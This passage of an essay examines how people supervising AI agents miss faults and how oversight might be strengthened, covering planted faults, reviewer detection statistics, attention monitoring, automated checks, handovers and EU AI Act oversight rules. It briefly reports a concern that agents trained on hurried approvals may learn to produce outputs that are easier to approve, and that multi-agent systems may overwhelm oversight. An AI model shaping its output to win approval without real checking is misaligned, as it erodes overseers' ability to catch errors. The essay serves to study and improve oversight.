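Giving supervisors more to do within the supervision would be safer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) collects several ways of doing this. A supervisor might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, choose between several options, or say what evidence would change their mind. This should reduce automation bias, because people have to form their own view before they can adopt the agent's.

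The paper reports no trial of these proposals with people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The time needed is a bigger obstacle. A supervisor who handles 1,000 actions a day and spends 30 seconds writing down a decision about each would spend more than eight hours on the writing alone, so employers could require written decisions for only a small number of actions.

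### Fewer approval requests

If people skim because reading everything takes too much effort, cutting the number of requests should help. Which requests are cut matters as much as how many. If an employer removes half of them at random, faults will be as rare as before among the rest, and half the faults will never reach a person. If the employer removes only requests for safe actions, the remaining requests will be more worth reading.

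People should also adopt a less strict criterion when faults make up a larger share of what they see. Buser's laboratory screeners took the test twice, once with threats in an eighth of the images and once with threats in half. When threats were common, they caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. They knew the proportion in advance, but the difference still took time to develop. Telling supervisors how common faults are may therefore affect them less than encountering faults at that rate.

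With an automated check in front of a human reviewer,

share of faults caught by the reviewer = share that the check passes on × share of those that the reviewer notices.

A reviewer who handles 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If the check approves 950 of them, the reviewer will have nearly ten minutes for each of the other 50. If the extra time raises the share of faults they notice in the actions they review from 15 to 60 percent, they will catch more faults overall as long as the check sends them more than a quarter of all faults.

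This makes even a mediocre check look worthwhile, but the rise to 60 percent is an assumption. People will not notice a fault they do not understand, however long they look at it. The reviewer also cannot catch the faults that the check approves. An employer could test the check by sending a random sample of approved actions to a person.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest another way to reduce interruptions, which is to let the agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. The reviewer still sees every change, and seeing related changes together may make an error easier to spot. But this suits only actions that people can undo. If the agent has already sent a batch of payments, the reviewer can audit them but can no longer approve or stop them.

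### Planted faults

Airports have long shown their screeners fake threats through a system called threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. It also records how many fakes each screener catches.

Planted faults make faults more common, so people's criterion for reporting one should become less strict. If people learn which planted faults they missed, complacency should also fall, as it seems to have done after failures during training in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. This feedback may also increase motivation. On the decoupling hypothesis, a planted fault should help only if it ends a daydream or makes the next one less likely, and people deep in a daydream may miss it too.

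Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who scored higher on the fake threats also tended to be better at finding the real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

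Results on fake images overstate how well screeners detect threats. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the fake images. An earlier study found that about a third of the fake images at one airport looked unrealistic.

The research also does not show that planting fake threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. The share of fake threats caught rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. Their study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without fake threats.

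Familiarity would be a bigger problem for people who supervise AI agents. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 fakes. A reviewer who saw 20 a day would see 1,000 in ten weeks. Employers would need a steady supply of new faults that resembled the agent's real mistakes, and would need to make sure the system never carried out a planted action, even if someone approved it.

A planted fault can also distract people from a real one. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they have found the fake threat. The airport made screeners inspect the image again without the fake. Likewise, a person reviewing an AI's actions who catches a planted fault should look again at the original action.

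### What twenty planted faults can measure

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 actions a day, and one of them is faulty. The employer cannot learn much from that one fault, and may never hear about it if the reviewer misses it. Planting 20 more faulty actions raises the share of faults from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent (21 out of 1,020), and adds only about ten minutes of work if each action takes half a minute to review.

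If the reviewer catches 12 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent. With so few faults, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent, so the reviewer might be missing most faults or only one in five. If they go on to catch 60 of 100 over a working week, the interval narrows to roughly 50 to 70 percent.

Even a precise estimate would apply only to planted faults at the new rate of 2 percent. The reviewer may have been more cautious about reporting faults when there was only one a day, and may become so again if the planting stops. Real faults may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

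The reviewer could have missed the eight faults for different reasons, which the count alone can't distinguish. One reviewer might daydream 40 percent of the time, miss every fault during those periods and catch every fault the rest of the time. Another might trust the agent and approve 40 percent of the actions without reading them. A third might read everything but reject an action only when it looks clearly dangerous. All three would catch about 12 of the 20 faults.

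Counting the harmless actions people reject can help separate a strict criterion from poor sensitivity. This was not possible with the airport data, because screeners also stopped bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Even a count without this problem would not distinguish a reviewer who daydreams from one who skips actions, since neither examines the actions they miss.

An employer would learn more by changing the work and measuring the detection rate again. If breaks raise the rate, tiredness or lost motivation was probably part of the problem. But one day's planted faults are too few to show this. If the reviewer catches 5 of 10 before a break and 7 of 10 after it, the difference could easily be due to chance. The employer would need about 90 planted faults in each condition, or nine days' worth, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 50 to 70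 percent.

Employers should be equally careful about judging individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, took an average of 125 fake threats per person. Where a low score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214.

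Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted fault could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. A single miss would be a poor trigger, because someone who catches 90 percent of planted faults still has an 88 percent chance of missing at least one of 20. Even good reviewers would set it off most days.

### Monitoring eyes and brain signals

If attention turns inward before a miss, a sensor might detect the change in time to prevent it. Gouraud and colleagues proposed in 2017 that signs of mind-wandering could help identify operators who are out of the loop. Nobody has yet made such detection work well enough for supervisors to rely on. In Ficarella and colleagues' experiment, eye measurements predicted whether the next response would be fast or slow only 56 percent of the time.

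Driver monitoring is easier because it mostly has to detect whether someone is looking at the road. It could have caught the operator in Tempe, who was looking down at a phone. It helps less with people who look at the road and still fail to act. The Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle did so despite reminders to watch the road.

A longer record of where a driver looks might be more useful than a momentary warning, since most of those drivers had looked at the road relatively little before they crashed. This pattern was identified after the crashes, so researchers would need to check whether it predicts crashes among other drivers.

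Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free attention for unrelated thoughts, but they leave open whether complacency or mind-wandering comes first. If complacency comes first, a warning may treat only a symptom, because supervisors may look back at the display but still expect to find nothing wrong.

Employers could instead watch how people work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This needs no camera, but it could mislead. The airport screeners Buser studied became faster during a session, yet at low and average workloads they caught as many test threats as before.

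All of this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to judge people's performance. Some of it may also be illegal in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the Act's prohibited practices. The ban has an exception for safety, and the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion. A camera that detects a driver's drooping eyelids is therefore probably lawful, but software that infers boredom from an office worker's face carries much more legal risk.

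### Automation that hands work back

An automated system can return routine work to people from time to time to keep them involved, or refer a case to them when its confidence is low.

The out-of-the-loop research supports returning routine work to people. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had kept more control coped better when the automation failed. Periods of manual work also give people practice, which should help counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The EDPS checklist recommends regularly testing how well people make decisions without the system. However, a programmer who writes code by hand for one afternoon a week gives up the agent's help for a tenth of their working time.

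Passing uncertain cases to people costs less and directs their attention to where it is most likely to be needed. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of a welfare system that alerts a person when a claimant's income records contradict what they declared. But it warns that a system may carry on even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers have built in a way to hand over the case.

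A system can also be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. If it hands over most of its difficult cases, supervisors may come to treat the absence of a request as evidence that it is working correctly. The complacency view therefore predicts that a good handover system will make people worse at catching failures that don't trigger a handover.

People also need time to take over. The Volvo drivers had about three seconds to act. An AI agent can usually wait for an answer, which makes its handovers much safer. But someone who has not looked at the work for hours will still need time to understand what the agent has done and why it stopped.

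### Whether agents wear down the people who supervise them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way AI agents are now designed damages the abilities that supervisors need. One person has to use the agent for their own work and supervise it at the same time. They face a stream of approval requests and more material than they can follow, so they stop paying close attention. As the agent does more of the work, they also get less practice and become worse at judging the results.

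They add that developers may make unchecked approval more common through training. If a tired supervisor approves a confident summary without checking it, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, the next version of the agent may learn to write summaries that are even easier to approve.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. People clearly approve requests without reading them. The evidence that AI makes people less skilled comes largely from work other than supervising agents. One study, for example, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence that programmers become worse at spotting bugs. The training loop is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in an agent.

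A sceptic could reply that the problem is asking people to approve so much. Automated checks could handle routine approvals, leaving people to give their full attention to a few decisions with serious consequences. This may be the only option when agents are very fast or numerous. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists as one danger that such systems can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene.

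Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their proposals include automated checks and limits on what agents may do without approval. They doubt that better tools will be enough, because a tool cannot give someone expertise they lack. They think organisations must also provide breaks, training and time to practise.

The sceptic has the stronger argument about everyday misses. Sending reviewers only the more suspicious actions addresses complacency, effort and the strict criterion, and it reduces the repetitive work that lets them daydream. They would also lose little skill, because people learn little from approving hundreds of commands without reading them.

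But the sceptic's plan depends on knowing in advance which decisions have serious consequences. An agent might copy a customer list to a temporary folder and later make that folder public. Each step could look routine to an automated check. Someone who sees only occasional difficult cases may also become less familiar with how the system normally behaves. Mitchell and colleagues are therefore right that supervisors should regularly do some of the work themselves.

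Neither side's plan, whether it relies on breaks or eye trackers, will work if the employer rewards people for approving quickly. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically identified supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Staff were responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

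### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. A programmer's coding agent will often fall outside this category.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

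- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The second item names automation bias, the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act. Article 14 does not mention mind-wandering, fatigue or how long someone may keep watch. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify that this support includes breaks, but a court might decide that it does.

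Also, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, being aware of it offers little protection. A provider could then satisfy this part of the law with a warning that does not change how anyone behaves.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person catches 60 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 percent. But people tend to miss the same difficult errors. If only one person in 12 notices a particular kind of error, as with the overlapping gym classes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, two people catch it about 16 percent of the time.

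None of these duties applies yet. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

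Official guidance on oversight is also late. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which help organisations decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that other guidelines will cover the requirements for high-risk systems. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. But by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, only one of these standards had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

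For now, the EDPS checklist is more specific than the Act about supervisors' attention. It recommends planting anomalies as "vigilance aids" and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. But it addresses only EU institutions and is not a test of legal compliance. The EDPS also takes four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. A supervisor whose mind is wandering when a fault appears could still meet all four conditions as the EDPS words them.

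Aviation law offers two models for the missing standards. One is a time limit, which is easy to enforce but may be stricter than the work requires, judging by Buser's studies. The other is to measure what people catch. Buser and colleagues report that EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores on fake threats fall below a set level. A similar rule for AI would make organisations show that their supervisors notice faults, whatever causes the misses. To be fair to supervisors, it would have to require enough planted faults to distinguish poor performance from bad luck.
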